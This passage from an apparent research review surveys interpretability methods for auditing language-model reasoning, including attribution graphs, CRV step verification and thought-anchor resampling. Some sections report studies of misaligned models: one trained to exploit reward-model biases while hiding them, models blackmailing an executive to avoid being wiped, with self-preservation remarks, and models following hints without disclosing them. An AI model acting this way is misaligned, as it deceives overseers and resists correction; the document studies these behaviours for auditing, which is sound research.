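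Pruning lowers these scores further. The graph for another acronym prompt had 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87. The default settings reduced it to 55 nodes and its completeness to 0.70. A version with 27 nodes, about as many as a reader could take in at a glance, scored 0.58.

These scores describe the replacement model. To check the graphs against the original model, the researchers removed every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and recorded how the features downstream of it changed. The rank correlation between influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both gave the same order. The researchers also disturbed the original 18-layer model and its replacement in the same way. One layer later, the changes in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they became less similar over the following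 layers. A short path in an attribution graph is therefore more trustworthy than a long one.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

### What is missing from a graph

Error nodes feed into other nodes but have no inputs of their own, so an auditor who follows a path back to one can go no further. They tend to dominate when a prompt is unlike the transcoder's training data. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request with deliberately scrambled spelling, which it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

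Attribution graphs omit inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the answer. Asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku replies that it doesn't know. A group of "can't answer" features appears to be active by default in conversations, and features for familiar people suppress it. When the question is about Michael Jordan, this suppression lets the model answer "basketball", but a standard graph of that answer leaves out the "can't answer" features because they are off or nearly off. Lindsey and colleagues found them by comparing the two prompts. Activating the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt made the model invent a sport. The reverse test partly failed, since activating the "unknown name" features in the Jordan prompt did not produce a refusal, contrary to what the graph suggested.

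Attribution graphs are generally better at explaining why a model wrote something than why it didn't. In the pens example from the first section, an auditor could use a graph to investigate what produced the wrong 62 in step 1, but would find it much harder to learn why the model did not detect the error until step 3.

Reading the graphs also takes a lot of work. Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained person can often spot the main mechanisms within ten minutes and get the overall picture in one to two hours, but interventions take additional time. Labels can be wrong even for simple features. The researchers first thought the "6 + 9" feature represented sums ending in 5, and noticed the mistake only because they could check its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. No such check exists for a feature such as one for harmful requests. Features can also be narrower than the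 concept a person has in mind. Across twelve prompts that the model completed with "during", no feature was active on all twelve. The next section covers one way to avoid labelling, which is to train a classifier on the structure of the graphs.

The most serious restriction for reasoning traces is that each graph explains only one output token. The graph for "77" in the pens example would treat everything before it as given, including the 72 in step 3. It could show whether the model added 72 and 5 or copied the 77 from a note in the prompt, but a second graph would be needed to show where the 72 came from. A graph for the 72 that the model repeats in step 4 would probably contain little more than an edge from the earlier 72, since the method handles copying badly.

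The pens trace is also unusually short. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that the method could handle prompts of up to about a hundred tokens at the time, while the average mathematics trace in *Thought Anchors* had 4,208. Even if the method could handle a trace that long, one person spending an hour on a graph for each token would need about two years of full-time work. An auditor would have to pick out the few tokens that matter, and in long reasoning it is often unclear which those are.

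### Explaining attention

Because the original method freezes attention, its graphs show that information moved from one token to another but not why. In some cases this makes them useless. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku writes "Sally", and the graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally". For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but it doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct, which an auditor would want to know.

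Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of this gap. An attention head calculates a score for each earlier token that it might read from. They split the score into contributions from pairs of features:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ × aⱼ × wᵢⱼ + other terms

Here i runs over the features at the current token and j over those at the earlier one. The weight wᵢⱼ depends on the head, and the other terms cover a constant bias and the reconstruction error. A large term means that this pair of features drew the head's attention to the earlier token. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributed to each edge, to find which heads to examine.

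In the Aunt Sally prompt, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from these heads' input at "Sally", the model predicted generic names for aunts instead. They had to do this for 3–10% of all heads, but for fewer than half as many once they froze the rest. They therefore think other heads were compensating, as in the self-repair described in the previous section.

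In the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to "correct answer" features on the option containing 1945, and moving those features to another option changed the model's answer. It is still only partly clear how the model identified 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the contributions from other tokens.

Unexpectedly, when the model was asked to say yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?", it did not clearly work out the banana's colour before comparing it with the stated one. Some heads responded when the stated colour matched the banana and others when it clashed, and which group was active determined the answer. The same heads appeared to check "18+5=23?", again with no clear sign that the model had calculated the sum. So when a trace contains a correction, as in step 3 of the pens example, the model may have detected that 62 was wrong before it had worked out 72.

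To separate the contributions of individual heads in this extension, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with a different kind of feature extractor, which makes the effects that pass through MLPs nonlinear. An edge may therefore hold only for the exact prompt. They also have no automatic way to find out why a head ignored the other tokens, although tokens compete for its attention.

### Use outside Anthropic

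Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library that draws attribution graphs for popular open models. The interpretability platform Neuronpedia hosts an accompanying website for exploring the graphs. According to Neuronpedia, groups from several organisations have since replicated the method. One replication, Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, examined a mechanism researchers already knew, so a graph can be checked against an independent account.

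The term "attribution graph" now also has a second meaning. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) belongs to a separate line of work that attributes an output to pieces of text rather than to features inside the model.

### Auditing a model with a hidden goal

Lindsey and colleagues also tried the method on a model with a known fault. Another team had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. According to the documents, reward models have certain biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. The team then trained the model to exploit some of these biases and to avoid mentioning them. The model also began to exploit biases it had not been trained to exploit, which suggests that it had learned a general goal of getting high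 scores from reward models.

One feature represented the supposed biases of reward models. It was active in all 100 short conversations the researchers tried, whatever the topic, but in only one when they removed the conversation format. Graphs of the model's odd behaviour contained this feature and several related ones. After a one-line poem, for example, the model tended to add a verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the features cut the probability of such a verse from about 48% to 12%. After a list of law schools, the model told the user to call the emergency services if they saw a crime in 42% of sampled continuations, and urged them to vote in 56%. With the features suppressed, these figures fell to 6% and 0%.

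When the model recommended chocolate as the best ingredient for soup, the graph showed only a weak path through the reward-model features. Stronger paths ran directly from ordinary cooking features, as if training had built in the habit separately. Suppressing the reward-model features still changed the answer to vegetables. As with feature A in the table above, a modest contribution can decide the outcome, so an auditor should not dismiss an edge just because it is weak.

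This task was easier than a real audit because the researchers knew the goal and had trained the transcoder on data that included the invented documents, which made it more likely to have a feature for the biases. They also examined the cosine prompts with a clear guess about what they would find. They say there is a very significant likelihood that the method would miss the computation that matters for safety, and that finding nothing should only slightly reduce suspicion of a model.

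They believe the graphs revealed mechanisms they would not have guessed, but call this a subjective judgement, made without registering hypotheses in advance or running a blinded comparison. To learn whether attribution graphs help auditors, someone would have to give the graphs to one group of auditors and only the model's text to another. Neither of the two original papers includes such a test.

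## Detecting faulty steps from attribution graphs

Deciding what each feature means is much of the work of reading an attribution graph. Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), which researchers at Meta and the University of Edinburgh first released in October 2025, skips that step. It reduces each graph to a list of numbers, such as how many features are active and how densely they connect, and a classifier uses these numbers to predict whether a reasoning step is correct. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) expected faulty computations to leave recognisable patterns, or "structural fingerprints", in these numbers.

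### From a written step to an error score

They worked with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open Meta model with 32 layers, and trained a transcoder for each layer. Every transcoder has 131,072 features, of which at most 128 are active on a given token. The method then has four stages:

1. The model solves a problem, and the researchers split its trace into steps.
2. They draw one attribution graph for each step, at the step's last token, and keep the nodes and edges that account for about 80% of the influence on the output.
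3. They calculate three families of statistics. Global statistics include the number of active features and the model's confidence in its next token. Node statistics describe how active and influential the nodes are, and in which layers they sit. Topological statistics describe the graph's shape, such as its density, its hubs and the shortest path from the prompt to the output.
4. A gradient-boosting classifier turns the statistics into an error score. It adds up many small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the mistakes of the trees before it.

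The classifier learns from steps labeled correct or incorrect. Zhao and colleagues generated arithmetic and Boolean (true-or-false) expressions with up to ten operators, and kept a step only if a program and a larger Llama model gave it the same label. For GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, they used the larger model's labels alone. Four of the researchers checked about 700 steps from the arithmetic and Boolean tasks. Their labels matched the larger model's on 84.1% of the steps and one another's on 87.3%.

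Most disagreements were about steps that followed a mistake, so the researchers discarded everything after the first wrong step in each trace. From the pens example, they would have kept only step 1. The classifier therefore never received a step like step 2, which adds correctly to a wrong number, or step 3, which corrects the mistake.

### How many errors it finds, and at what price

The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen wrong step a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%. The false-positive rate at 95% detection is closer to a reviewer's experience. It is the share of correct steps flagged when the threshold is low enough to flag 95% of the wrong ones.

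| Task | AUROC, CRV | AUROC, best baseline | False positives, CRV | False positives, best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 92.47 | 76.45 | 37.09% | 63.33% |
| GSM8K | 70.17 | 62.55 | 79.61% | 86.34% |
| Boolean | 75.87 | 58.81 | 79.17% | 88.42% |

CRV beat every baseline on all three tasks, but it would still raise many false alarms because wrong steps are rare. Only 1.2% of the arithmetic steps were wrong. Out of 10,000 such steps, CRV would flag 114 of the 120 errors and about 3,660 correct steps, or 32 false alarms for each error it caught. A reviewer who checked only the flagged steps could still skip 62% of all steps and would miss six errors.

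On GSM8K, where 6.6% of the steps were wrong, there would be about 12 false alarms for each real error. The reviewer would have to read 81% of all the steps, which saves little over reading the whole trace. On the Boolean task, where 0.2% of the steps were wrong, there would be more than 400 false alarms for each real error.

A reviewer who can accept missing more errors gets a shortlist with a smaller share of false alarms. Averaged over all detection rates, about 29% of the arithmetic steps that CRV flags are wrong, compared with less than 6% for the best baseline. On GSM8K, the figures are 14% and 11%.

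CRV may raise false alarms because some correct steps have statistics similar to those of wrong steps. When Zhao and colleagues plotted the statistics in two dimensions, the wrong steps fell among the correct ones, while one region contained only correct steps. CRV may therefore be more useful for confirming that steps are correct than for identifying errors.

### What the classifier picks up

The researchers removed one family of statistics at a time and retrained the arithmetic classifier. AUROC fell from 92.47 to 90.89 without the topological statistics, to 89.62 without the global statistics, and to 88.31 without the node statistics. So the shape of the graph adds little once the classifier has statistics on how active and influential the nodes are. But the families overlap, and the researchers did not report how well the topological statistics do alone. Some node statistics also depend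 on the graph, since a node's influence comes from its paths to the output.

The type of classifier matters less than the statistics. Logistic regression, which only weights and adds the statistics, scored higher than gradient boosting on GSM8K (73.8) and slightly higher on the Boolean task.

The total number of active features, one of the most informative statistics, may mostly measure the length of the text so far. On a conference poster, Zhao and colleagues show five statistics that differ between right and wrong GSM8K steps, and this total has the largest gap, at 0.86 standard deviations. Each token can have 128 active features in each of 32 layers, or 4,096 altogether, so the total is roughly 4,096 times the number of tokens. The plotted values run from about 0.5 million to 2 million, which corresponds to about 120 to 490 tokens, a reasonable length for a word problem and part of its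 solution.

A classifier could therefore beat guessing on GSM8K partly by using the amount of text before the step, and none of the baselines uses length alone. Length is unlikely to be the whole explanation. On arithmetic, CRV stayed ahead of the baselines when the researchers compared expressions with the same number of operators, and it lost less than three points without the global statistics, which include this count.

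The classifier also transfers poorly between tasks. After training on arithmetic, it scored 57.04 on GSM8K, below the best baseline, even though GSM8K problems involve a lot of arithmetic. After training on Boolean expressions, it scored 44.37, worse than guessing. Zhao and colleagues conclude that different kinds of reasoning fail in different ways inside the model, but differences in length and format between the tasks could produce the same result. Training on all three tasks together restored the scores to 90.51 on arithmetic and 70.62 on GSM8K, so one classifier can cover several tasks if labelled errors are available from each.

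A graph drawn at the last token of a step explains what the model was about to write next. In step 1 of the pens example, the model would already have written 62 by then. CRV may thus partly detect how the model reacts to a mistake rather than how it made one. The researchers also tried drawing the graph at the end of the previous step. AUROC fell to 85.95 on arithmetic, still well above the baselines, and hardly changed on GSM8K. Some warning signs therefore exist before the model has written any of the faulty step.

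It is less clear that finding faulty steps requires a graph. Zhao and colleagues compared CRV with probes, which are simple classifiers that read the model's hidden states directly. The probes scored only about 54 on arithmetic and 56 on GSM8K. For GSM8K and the Boolean task, the best layer for the probes was the token embeddings, where the model has not yet computed anything.

Other researchers have had far more success with probes. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports 80–90% accuracy in the final layers on arithmetic steps written in a fixed format. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) used a probe to predict whether a complete trace ends in a wrong answer, and reached an AUROC of 81 for Llama 3.1 8B on new mathematics problems. These tasks differ from CRV's, so the scores are not directly comparable, but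 they suggest that the CRV experiments used weak probes and that a better one might detect errors as well as the graph does with much less computation.

### Repairing a step

An attribution graph is more useful for debugging than a probe's score because it contains features that researchers can switch off. Zhao and colleagues showed this with the expression 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). The model multiplied too early, and CRV flagged the step. The classifier's most important statistics pointed to an unusually active feature in a late layer, which the researchers traced in the graph to a last-layer feature associated with multiplication. They reran the model up to the mistake and held that last-layer feature at zero.

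| Step | Original run | With the feature silenced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 + 9 = 14 | 5 + 9 = 14 |
| 2 | 7 × 14 = 98 | 14 + 7 = 21 |
| 3 | 98 + 7 = 105 | 7 × 21 = 147 |

The answer changed from 105 to the correct 147. In another example, the model turned −(5 + (4 × 9)) into −1 − 41 = −42. With a multiplication feature amplified, it wrote −1 × 41 = −41 instead.

The first repair is good evidence that the multiplication feature contributed to that mistake, since the model did not make it with the feature off. It is much weaker evidence that CRV can guide repairs in general. A feature in the last layer directly affects the next token, so turning this one off may have done little more than make the model less likely to write "Multiply". The model also gets 94.8% of expressions with three operators right, so the correct operation was probably its next most likely output.

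Zhao and colleagues call the repair a proof of concept and give no success rate. A proper test would cover many flagged errors and compare changing the chosen feature with changing other active features and with having the model rewrite the step. It would also have to count how often the same change makes a correct step wrong.

Yuan and colleagues tested repairs on whole sets of problems, with poor results. They took the direction in the hidden states that best predicted an error and subtracted it while two Qwen models wrote their reasoning. Accuracy changed by −6 to +4 percentage points across the settings they tried. Replacing hidden states with those from a correct trace cut the smaller model's accuracy from 65% to 35%. But one variant raised the larger model's accuracy from 33% to 47% on problems it solves only some of the time.

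They conclude that the error signal is useful for diagnosis but not for repair. Their method applied one general direction to every problem, while the CRV repairs changed a feature with a specific meaning at a specific step, so both results can be true. But as with causal tracing and editing, changing a sign of a fault doesn't necessarily repair the fault.

### Successors in 2026

*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the closest successor, applies the method to computer code, with one graph for each line. It shares an author with the CRV paper and uses Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Its classifier reached an AUROC of 79.89 for Python, 72.21 for C++ and 68.06 for Java, while no baseline scored above 60. When set to detect 95% of faulty lines, it also flagged 78–81% of correct ones. It scored between 53 and 62 when trained on one programming language and tested on another.

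CodeCircuit thus reproduces CRV's main strengths and weaknesses on another model, but the comparison leaves out trained probes, and the labels come from GPT-4o rather than from running the code. In the one repair the paper describes in detail, the model had written a search function that could loop forever because it set the upper limit to the midpoint of the range. Suppressing one feature made the model correctly set the limit to one below the midpoint. The paper also reports successful corrections from amplifying features, but not how many.

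Graph shape seems to matter more when a model has to combine information from several documents to answer a question. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) drew attribution graphs for Llama 3 8B as it answered such questions, merging features so that each node stood for a token. Graphs of correct answers had longer paths and more connections, and depended less on a single hub. A classifier using these graphs was on average 11.53% more accurate than the model's own yes-or-no judgement of its answer, a fairly weak baseline.

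The same researchers noticed that when the model answered wrongly, it had drawn heavily on the documents before processing the question. They adjusted the model's attention to counter this, and accuracy on 667 questions rose from 56.5% to 61.6%. This repair is more systematic than the fixes to individual cases in CRV and CodeCircuit, although the researchers appear to have used the same questions to find the pattern.

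Graph statistics seem less useful for identifying what kind of mistake a model has made. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined 57 failures in mathematics, coding and following instructions, and found no structural measure that separated them into clear groups. None of these studies repeats the CRV experiments on the original data, so CRV's advantage over other methods on arithmetic has still been shown by only one team on one model.

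### Cost and models that revise their work

Zhao and colleagues estimate that CRV takes orders of magnitude more computing than the alternatives. They trained the transcoders on 10 billion tokens of text with 32 H200 chips, and CRV must then build a separate graph for every step of every trace. They present the method as a scientific instrument rather than a practical checker.

They also left out models that search and backtrack, because the computation behind a single step is harder to study in their traces. Advanced reasoning models work this way, so the exclusion covers many of the traces an auditor would most want to check. A wrong step in such a trace may do no harm, as with step 1 of the pens example.

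Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, therefore looked instead for the step after which almost no continuation of a failed trace reached the right answer. To find it, they had two Qwen3 reasoning models continue each failed trace from many points. No single probe located this step better than always picking the point a fixed fraction of the way through the trace. An average of five probes beat this baseline in one of two settings.

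Subhnil and colleagues found that transcoder features helped a little in determining whether a problem was beyond the model from the start or one step ruined a promising attempt. On the larger model, a classifier using the features' activations scored 5.5 AUROC points above the best method that ignored the model's internal states. They did not build attribution graphs, so CRV's graph statistics might do better.

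Graphs of backtracking may be hard to interpret. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) includes a graph for the word "Wait" where a model began to backtrack from its proposed answer of 70. The largest contributions came from features that promote words of hesitation, and the researchers found no meaningful contribution from the 70. Their graphs leave out most of the computation that the model shares with its predecessor, and the model may have checked the number there.

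## Thought anchors: testing which sentences change the outcome

An attribution graph explains one output token, but a remark such as "wait, let me check that" may matter only because of what the model writes several lines later. Bogdan and colleagues therefore tested how the rest of a reasoning trace depends on each sentence. They call sentences with outsized influence "thought anchors". To find them, they had the model rewrite parts of its traces, examined which sentences it attended to, and blocked that attention.

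### Why forcing an early answer undervalues plans

Earlier studies often measured a sentence's importance by interrupting the model. A researcher stops the trace after each sentence, adds words such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and records how the answer changes. In the pens example, a model that had to answer right after writing "wait" in step 3 would probably still give 67, because it has not yet written 72. In this test, the multiplication would appear to produce the correct answer, even if the model would never have repeated it without the "wait".

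Bogdan and colleagues interrupted the model at every sentence and made it answer immediately, repeating this 100 times per sentence. Sentences that carry out calculations had the largest effects on these forced answers. A plan has little effect on a forced answer because the model has had no chance to act on it.

### Resampling a sentence

Their main method lets the model finish its reasoning. For each sentence in a trace, it works as follows:

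1. Cut the trace just before the sentence and have the model continue to a final answer 100 times. Each continuation opens with a newly written sentence.
2. Cut the trace just after the original sentence and again collect 100 continuations.
3. From the continuations without the original sentence, keep only those whose opening sentence has a different meaning. A small language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and two sentences count as different if their cosine similarity is below 0.8, the median in the dataset.
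4. Compare the final answers in the two sets.

Without the filter, many of the replacements would simply restate the original. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

counterfactual importance = Σ P(answer without the sentence) × ln [P(answer without) / P(answer with)]

Suppose the pens model answers 77 and 67 equally often without a sentence, but with it answers 77 in 80% of cases and 67 in the other 20%. The sentence's importance is then 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

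A sentence that cut the share of correct answers to 20% would also score 0.22, so the score does not show whether a sentence helped. The score can also rise when only the shares of the wrong answers change. If the correct answer, 77, appears half the time either way, but the shares of two wrong answers move from 25% each to 45% and 5%, the score is about 0.26.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, criticise the measure on both points. They instead use a step's advantage, the change in the probability of reaching a chosen answer once the step is in place. In the first example, a rise from 50% to 80% gives an advantage of +0.30.

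Advantage does not filter by meaning, so a step that the model would write on every attempt scores zero, even if the answer logically requires it. Du and colleagues defend this by arguing that such a step adds nothing to what one could already predict. An auditor who wants to know what would happen without the step needs the filter, but the filter works badly in these cases. If 95 of 100 replacements restate the original, only five are left to compare, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that scores become unreliable with fewer than about ten.

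### Which sentences mattered

Bogdan and colleagues took their 20 traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model from DeepSeek. They ran the model ten times on each of 1,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. They then chose ten problems that it solved in 25–75% of attempts and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. They ignored the rest of a trace once more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer.

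GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sorted the sentences into eight types. Plans and expressions of uncertainty, which include backtracking, had higher counterfactual importance than recalled facts or calculations. Calculations were the most common type, at 33% of sentences, compared with 16% for plans and 14% for uncertainty. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same pattern.

Du and colleagues found a somewhat different pattern in a small Qwen3 model. In its correct traces, expressions of uncertainty were again among the steps most likely to matter, but so were calculations. In incorrect traces, the statement of the final answer was the most likely to matter, although it had scored lowest in the earlier study. The two teams used different models and measures, and Du and colleagues split the traces at blank lines rather than into sentences. There is therefore better evidence that backtracking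 matters than that calculation does not.

Both studies depend on problems that the model does not always answer the same way, because resampling cannot show that a sentence made a difference if the answer never changes. Du and colleagues found that on easier sets of problems, fewer traces contained a step that shifted the probability of the answer by more than ten percentage points.

### Receiver heads

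Bogdan and colleagues examined the model's attention heads to see whether the model itself treats some sentences as special. For each head, they averaged the attention weights between every pair of sentences, then calculated how much attention each sentence received from those at least four places later. Some heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrate on a few sentences. They identify these heads by their kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values lie far from the rest.

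Receiver heads attended most to plans, expressions of uncertainty and checks, and little to calculations. This fits the resampling results, but attention to a sentence does not prove that the sentence changed anything. A sentence's position also affects its score, because later sentences share attention with a larger number of preceding ones.

In a separate experiment on 32 problems, the researchers disabled 512 of the model's 1,920 heads. Accuracy fell from 64% to 28% when they chose the heads with the highest kurtosis, and to 37% when they mostly chose other heads from the same layers. Disabling 128 heads made no significant difference in either case. Receiver heads seem to matter more than other heads, but the experiment does not show that this is because of the particular sentences they attend to.

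### From a matrix to a graph

A dependency graph needs to show how sentences affect one another as well as the answer. Resampling can supply this too:

importance of A for B = P(a sentence like B appears with A) − P(a sentence like B appears with A replaced)

In one trace, the problem was to find how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. The sentence planning to count the 4s in the units place raised by 0.39 the probability of a later sentence that starts the count. Some effects were negative, which a graph of premises and conclusions cannot represent. For example, adding up all the 4s lowered by 0.22 the probability of a particular later sentence that rechecks them.

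These are total effects, which include everything that happens between A and B. To isolate direct effects, the researchers used attention suppression. They kept the trace's text unchanged, prevented all later tokens from attending to one sentence, and measured how much the model's predictions changed at each later token. Averaging these changes over the tokens of a later sentence gave one score for the pair.

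In the pens example, replacing step 3 could change step 4 and therefore the answer, which is a total effect. Blocking attention to step 3 should have only a small direct effect on the answer, because "72 + 5 = 77" stays in place and the model can still copy the 77 from there. But blocking doesn't fully separate the two effects, because it also changes the hidden states that the model computes at step 4, and the answer can depend on those.

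Either method produces a matrix with a score for every pair of sentences. To turn it into a DAG, one chooses a threshold and draws an arrow for each score above it. For the pens trace, attention suppression might give these invented scores:

| Blocked step | Effect on step 2 | Effect on step 3 | Effect on step 4 | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Step 2 | | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
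| Step 3 | | | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Step 4 | | | | 0.9 |

A threshold of 0.5 leaves three arrows and keeps the two branches of the logical graph separate. Lowering it to 0.25 adds arrows from steps 1 and 2 to step 3, which show that the model was correcting its earlier work. The same measurements support two different accounts of step 3, depending on the threshold.

Bogdan and colleagues released a website that draws traces this way, using the resampling scores. More important sentences appear as larger nodes, and users can compare alternative continuations. In a 2026 presentation of their follow-up work, the researchers suggest using it for interpretability and offline debugging.

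The choice of method can change the graph as much as the choice of threshold. Scores from resampling and attention suppression correlate at only about 0.20. The correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 traces, and it rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five places apart, where most effects should be direct. Bogdan and colleagues consider this agreement substantial, partly because resampling is noisy. It is good evidence that the methods have something in common, but one matrix is a poor guide to the order of scores in the other. Neither matrix has to match the links a reader would infer from the text, as the next section explains.

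### Twenty bits or nineteen

The main case study in *Thought Anchors* is a trace about how many binary digits, or bits, the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits, which suggests 20. But the first 6 becomes 0110, and its leading zero does not count, so the answer is 19. These are the main sentences in the trace:

| Sentence | Content |
|---|---|
| 8 | Five digits of four bits each make 20 bits |
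| 12 | Doubts this, and wonders about a leading zero |
| 13 | Suggests converting the number to decimal instead |
| 32 | Completes the sum, 419,430 |
| 43 | Notes that this method gives 19 bits |
| 46 | Decides to check the calculations |
| 59 | Finds that they seem correct |
| 65 | Asks why there is a difference |
| 66 | Suggests that leading zeros do not count |

Between sentences 6 and 12, the model became steadily less likely to reach the correct answer. Sentence 13 raised that probability sharply and had the highest counterfactual importance in the trace. In one replacement for sentence 13, the model began by writing the first digit as 0110 and ended with a wrong answer. Forcing the model to answer at sentence 13 does not reveal the sentence's importance, because the model has not converted anything by then.

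A person reading the trace might well choose sentence 66, which explains the mistake, but the model had reached 19 before that sentence. Sentence 12 also looks important because it mentions the leading zero, but the chance of a correct answer was still falling at that point.

Attention suppression revealed a different part of the structure. Bogdan and colleagues single out the links from sentence 12 to sentences 43 and 66, from 43 to 65, and from 32 to 46 and 59. These connect a doubt, a discrepancy and an explanation, and also a calculation and its check. None of them starts at sentence 13, which did most to change the outcome. Its influence presumably passes through the calculations that follow it, so a graph of only the strongest direct links could leave it out.

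### Cost, noise and repeated information

Resampling takes a lot of compute. A trace of average length requires about 14,400 continuations. If each is on average half as long as the original, the model must generate about 30 million tokens to analyse that one trace. Attention suppression needs only about one pass through the trace for each sentence.

Estimates from even 100 continuations are noisy. A measured share of 50% has a standard error of five percentage points, or about seven if the filter removes half of the continuations. Random differences also tend to push up the estimated KL divergence, because it cannot be negative. Du and colleagues reduce this problem by looking for lasting changes across neighbouring steps instead of testing every step separately.

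The similarity threshold is also somewhat arbitrary. At 0.8, about half of all replacements count as different, whether or not a person would agree. Two calculations that differ in one digit can score as very similar, even though that digit may determine the answer.

Like adding noise in causal tracing, suppressing attention to a sentence puts the model in a condition it never encountered in training, so some of the measured effect may be a reaction to the unfamiliarity. Bogdan and colleagues therefore check the method against resampling, but the weak correlation between the two provides only limited reassurance.

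Repeated information can hide a dependency, as in the problem of Suzy and Billy. In the bits trace, sentence 33 restates the 419,430 from sentence 32, so blocking either sentence leaves the number available in the other.

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), propose AttriCoT, which fits a causal model relating each part of a trace to the probability of the text that follows. The method is not limited to blocking one sentence at a time, and the number of passes it needs grows only in proportion to the number of parts. They also point out that attention suppression measures changes in all the model's predictions at a given place, not just in the probability of what it actually wrote. For example, blocking a sentence could change the probabilities of unlikely alternatives to "72" without making "72" any less likely.

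### When a deleted idea returns

Models often bring a deleted idea back. In *Thought Branches*, Macar and colleagues measured how persistently they do this, using a scenario in which a model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive is about to have it wiped and that the executive is having an affair. They collected 20 traces ending in blackmail from each of four models. They then measured each sentence's resilience, the number of times they had to resample before its content stayed out of the trace.

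Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience and disappeared after about one to four rounds. The researchers then compared the original traces with continuations in which the content never returned. Removing these statements had almost no effect on the outcome, with a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. Removing plans had a larger effect. The ordinary measure of counterfactual importance had given all types of sentence similar scores.

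A monitor reading these traces could easily mistake the remarks about survival for the motive. But the stricter measure selects continuations by what happened after the change. An idea may not reappear because the model had already started moving towards a different decision, and the comparison would then mix the effect of the idea with the effect of that shift. Macar and colleagues caution that their result does not settle whether self-preservation influences the models internally.

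### Edited and resampled text

They also tested whether inserting a sentence of doubt or ethical concern would deter the model from blackmail. Sentences written by hand, by another model, or by the same model in a different trace all had average effects close to zero. The researchers then had the model generate candidate sentences at the same point and inserted those that expressed the intended meaning. These had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail.

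The difference may arise because a sentence the model would not have written there does not fit the context, so the model ignores or overrides it. In the blackmail scenario, 24.5% of handwritten sentences had no effect on the text immediately after them, compared with 11.4% of resampled ones.

The pattern reversed on mathematics problems, where only 9.2% of handwritten sentences had no immediate effect, compared with 32.3% of resampled ones. This may be because a mathematical correction depends less on context. Editing a trace by hand can therefore underestimate how much a sentence matters, though not equally on every task.

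### Hints without a single anchor

Some influences on a model's answer have no anchor sentence in its reasoning. Macar and colleagues gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They selected 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of that answer by at least ten percentage points. For each question, they chose one trace that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied progressively longer openings of each trace, adding one sentence at a time, into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 continuations of each.

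The model gave the hinted answer more often as the copied part got longer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had influenced many small choices, including whether to reconsider. "Wait" appeared 30% less often in traces written with a hint. Macar and colleagues describe this as nudged reasoning rather than a made-up justification for a fixed answer.

Such a nudge could easily disappear from a graph. If 40 sentences each raise the chance of the wrong answer by one percentage point, together they add 40 points, but a five-point threshold would remove all of them. The graph would also have no node for the hint unless it included the prompt.

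When the hint stays in the prompt, the trace may have little effect on the answer. Du and colleagues asked a small Qwen3 model for moral judgements about everyday conflicts. At least one step clearly changed the probability of the answer in 58% of traces without a hint, but in only 15% of traces with one, because the answer was often nearly certain from the start.

To study hiring decisions, Macar and colleagues resampled fewer times at each point but used many more traces. They generated 500 traces for each combination of résumé and candidate name, continued each trace once from every sentence, and grouped similar sentences together. For one résumé, sentences noting that the candidate was bilingual lowered the chance of an interview by 5.9 percentage points. Traces containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in rejection 99% of the time, but that sentence had almost no effect of its own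 because earlier sentences had already determined the outcome.

### A replication with court cases

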